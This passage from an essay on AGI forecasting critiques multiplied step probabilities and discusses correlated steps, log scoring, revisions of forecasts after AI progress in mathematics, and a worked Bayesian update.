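| No derailment by regulation | 70% | 0.7% |
| No delay caused by AI itself | 90% | 0.7% |
| No derailment by war | 70% | 0.5% |
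| No derailment by pandemics | 90% | 0.4% |
| No derailment by a depression | 95% | 0.4% |

They admit that multiplying ten probabilities almost guarantees a low result, but they say their steps are general enough to cover different routes to the same goal. They also say they estimated each probability assuming the earlier steps had succeeded. For instance, they assume that a world with suitable algorithms would build chip factories much faster than today's world does, but would also face a higher risk of war.

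The adjustments may still be too small, because the first five steps share causes. One is how much computation AGI needs. If it needs little, running costs are low and the world already has most of the necessary chips. By the paper's own estimates, AGI could need anywhere from 100,000 silicon wafers to a billion. Another is help from AI, which could speed up work on algorithms, robots and chips at the same time.

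An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that each of five steps has a 40 per cent chance of success. If they are independent, the chance that all five succeed is 0.4⁵, or about 1 per cent. Now suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that AI greatly accelerates research, in which case each step has an 85 per cent chance, and that otherwise each has a 10 per cent chance. Each step considered alone still has a 40 per cent chance, since 0.4 × 0.85 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.4. But the chance that all five succeed is

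0.4 × 0.85⁵ + 0.6 × 0.1⁵ = 17.7 per cent

The result is 17 times higher, although no single step has become easier. The success of the first step is evidence that AI is accelerating research, so the probability of the second step should then be 74 per cent and that of the third 83. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's probabilities for their technical steps do not rise in this way. They could reply that the later steps are harder, which may be true of robots, but the table doesn't show how much this affects each figure.

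Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate of the brain's computation also looks too high as a guide to what machines need. A model with 5 trillion parameters, Patel's figure for a leading one, performs at most about 10^13 operations per token, or 10^15 a second at 100 tokens a second. On the same assumptions, the 10,000 agents that OpenAI used for the Navier–Stokes problem together performed about 10^19 operations a second, less than the estimate for one brain. This comparison covers only mathematics, while Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were forecasting machines that could do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, which robots are still far from doing.

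Bouchard forecast a less than 1 in 1,000 chance of AGI before the end of 2032. He assumed that language models can't have correct new ideas, but results in mathematics in 2026 showed that they can. His premise that they learn inefficiently in training still stands.

The logarithmic rule is one fair way to score such a forecast when it falls due. The penalty is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. If AGI has not arrived by then, someone who said 0.1 per cent gets a penalty of 0.001, and someone who said 20 per cent gets 0.22. If it has arrived, the penalties are 6.9 and 1.6. Saying 0.1 per cent instead of 20 therefore gives a lower average penalty only if the true chance is below about 4 per cent. Because a very low probability reduces the penalty only slightly when it is right but adds a lot when it is wrong, it needs premises that are nearly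 certain.

### Patel changes his mind

Patel's forecasts are useful because he published several of them, with dates and reasons. In June 2025 he named two milestones he would take an even bet on. By 2028, AI would do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing missing invoices, as well as a competent manager could in a week. By 2032, it would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person. He also thought AGI was most likely this decade, because developers could not keep increasing computation at the same rate after 2030.

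In December 2025, Dwarkesh Patel expected AGI within a decade or two, and human-level learning on the job in five to ten years. In *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he responded to the idea that developers might first automate AI research and have the automated researchers solve the problem of learning. He found it very implausible that machines without a child's basic ability to learn could discover an algorithm that people had failed to find for most of a century. This is the closest he came to the developmental argument, though his point was about children's ability to learn, not how long they take to grow up.

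Eleven months later, Patel accepted almost the same reply. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he writes that earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He expects it to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and perhaps as early as 2027.

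AI's progress in mathematics did a lot to change Patel's mind. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and by autumn 2026 one had solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that these systems prove theorems but show little sign of asking deep questions or founding new fields. Patel answers that AI research depends less on deep questions than mathematics does. A company mostly wants to know whether a change makes training more efficient, and it can measure that. He also cites METR, which spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that progress there on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of AI.

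He still thinks models can't learn on the job, but he has changed his mind about whether developers need to fix this before AI research speeds up. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, published on 24 November, he says that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but still cannot be his video editor, and that people master new video games much faster than AI does. The ARC-AGI-3 results are some evidence against the second point, though those games are far simpler than commercial ones.

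Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, accepts that AI can help with research but doubts that each improvement will keep speeding up the next for long if computing power and real data stay fixed. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, published on 27 November, Erdil puts the chance of an explosion of progress that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 at 10 to 20 per cent. His median estimate for full automation is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, puts the chance of such an explosion above 50 per cent and expects AI's current inefficiency at learning to disappear once AI does the research.

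Erdil gives a later date because he expects limits to computing power and data, not because he thinks AI needs an upbringing, so one can expect a long wait without accepting the developmental argument. An earlier interview with him and his colleague Tamay Besiroglu was titled *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, which suggests that his estimate has shortened too.

*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that many other people revised their forecasts in November, but they were largely responding to the same METR report. Ten people who change their minds after reading one report provide much less evidence than ten who do so after separate investigations.

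### The opposite mistake

Optimists also have a poor forecasting record. Of the 31 predictions about self-driving cars that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders collected, 27 had already failed by 2023. In 2016, Allyn-Feuer had written that cars able to drive themselves within set limits would not be on sale or close to it by 2021, because of the long tail of unusual situations on the road. Several large car companies had wrongly predicted that they would be.

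The list is a better reference class than childhood in one way, because it has 31 members. But the members are not independent, since people who watch the same demonstrations tend to make the same mistake. The list measures how often optimistic dates fail, but gives little idea of how late the technology will be. Waymo was running a large driverless service by 2026, so anyone who concluded from those failures that such cars were impossible was also wrong.

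The companies saw a car handle most situations and underestimated how long the remaining ones would take. Patel could be making a similar mistake if an AI researcher needs judgement that its measurable tasks do not test. Progress in mathematics cannot rule that out, because a wrong proof does little harm when a program can reject it, while a wrong decision in a large training run can waste months of computing. Erdil's two predictions for 2027 will soon provide some evidence. He expects AI that can beat any game sold on Steam, the main online shop for computer games, and robots that fold laundry at about human speed.

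### Rules for using the comparison

Suppose someone wants to forecast when a machine could teach a class of eight-year-olds as well as an average teacher. They should first name the constraint that is supposed to carry over from people to machines, rather than start from the average teacher's age. One possible constraint is that a teacher finds out only at the end of term whether a method worked.

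The next question is whether the machine could replace that experience by studying records of earlier lessons, trying different methods in a thousand classrooms at once, or giving short tests each week. If it still needed ten corrections in a row, and each had to wait for the end of a term, they would take a little over three years in a school with three terms a year. Because this forecast has a reason for its length, an opponent can dispute the number of corrections or suggest a faster test.

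Both sides should also agree on a measure before they see any results. They might compare a year's progress by the machine's pupils with that of similar pupils who have human teachers, and state how large a difference would change their minds. Otherwise, supporters of the machine can cite good arithmetic marks and sceptics can cite a playground fight without either side having to revise its view.

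The forecaster should also make a separate forecast for each part of the job. A machine may explain fractions well years before it can notice that a quiet child is being bullied, although people who can do one can usually learn to do the other. But the forecaster should not multiply the probabilities for all the parts as if they were independent, because some advances, such as better understanding of speech and faces, would help with several parts at once.

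### A worked update

If people agree beforehand on what would count as evidence, they can also calculate how much a result should change their minds. Suppose the strong claim is that no machine will learn unfamiliar situations efficiently without a long upbringing among people, and the weak claim is that current systems learn less efficiently in training than people do. For simplicity, we can assume that the weak claim is true whenever the strong one is. The result to consider is that a model without such an upbringing learns unfamiliar games in fewer moves than people, as GPT-6 Astra did on ARC-AGI-3.

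The figures below are illustrative. Each row multiplies the probability someone gave to a view beforehand by how likely the result would be if that view were true. Dividing each product by their total, 0.296, gives the probability of that view after seeing the result.

| View | Before | Chance of the result | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both claims true | 30% | 2% | 0.006 | 2% |
| Only the weak claim true | 60% | 40% | 0.240 | 81% |
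| Neither claim true | 10% | 50% | 0.050 | 17% |

The probability of the strong claim falls from 30 to 2 per cent. The weak claim is true in the first two rows, so its probability falls only from 90 to 83 per cent. The strong claim falls further because it made the result very unlikely, whereas the weak claim allowed that a system that trained inefficiently could still learn quickly afterwards.

A supporter could object that small games are so easy that a machine might well master them even if the strong claim were true. If the chance in the first row is 20 per cent instead of 2, the probability of the strong claim falls only to 17 per cent. The supporter can legitimately choose the higher figure before seeing the scores, but then machines' failures at these games, such as the best model's score of half a per cent in March 2026, are not strong evidence for the claim either.

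Later scores from Google's and Anthropic's models add little to the first result, because they come from the same games and similar training methods. They do not justify repeating the whole calculation for each one. A more independent test would be whether a robot can learn to work in unfamiliar kitchens after a few hours' practice.
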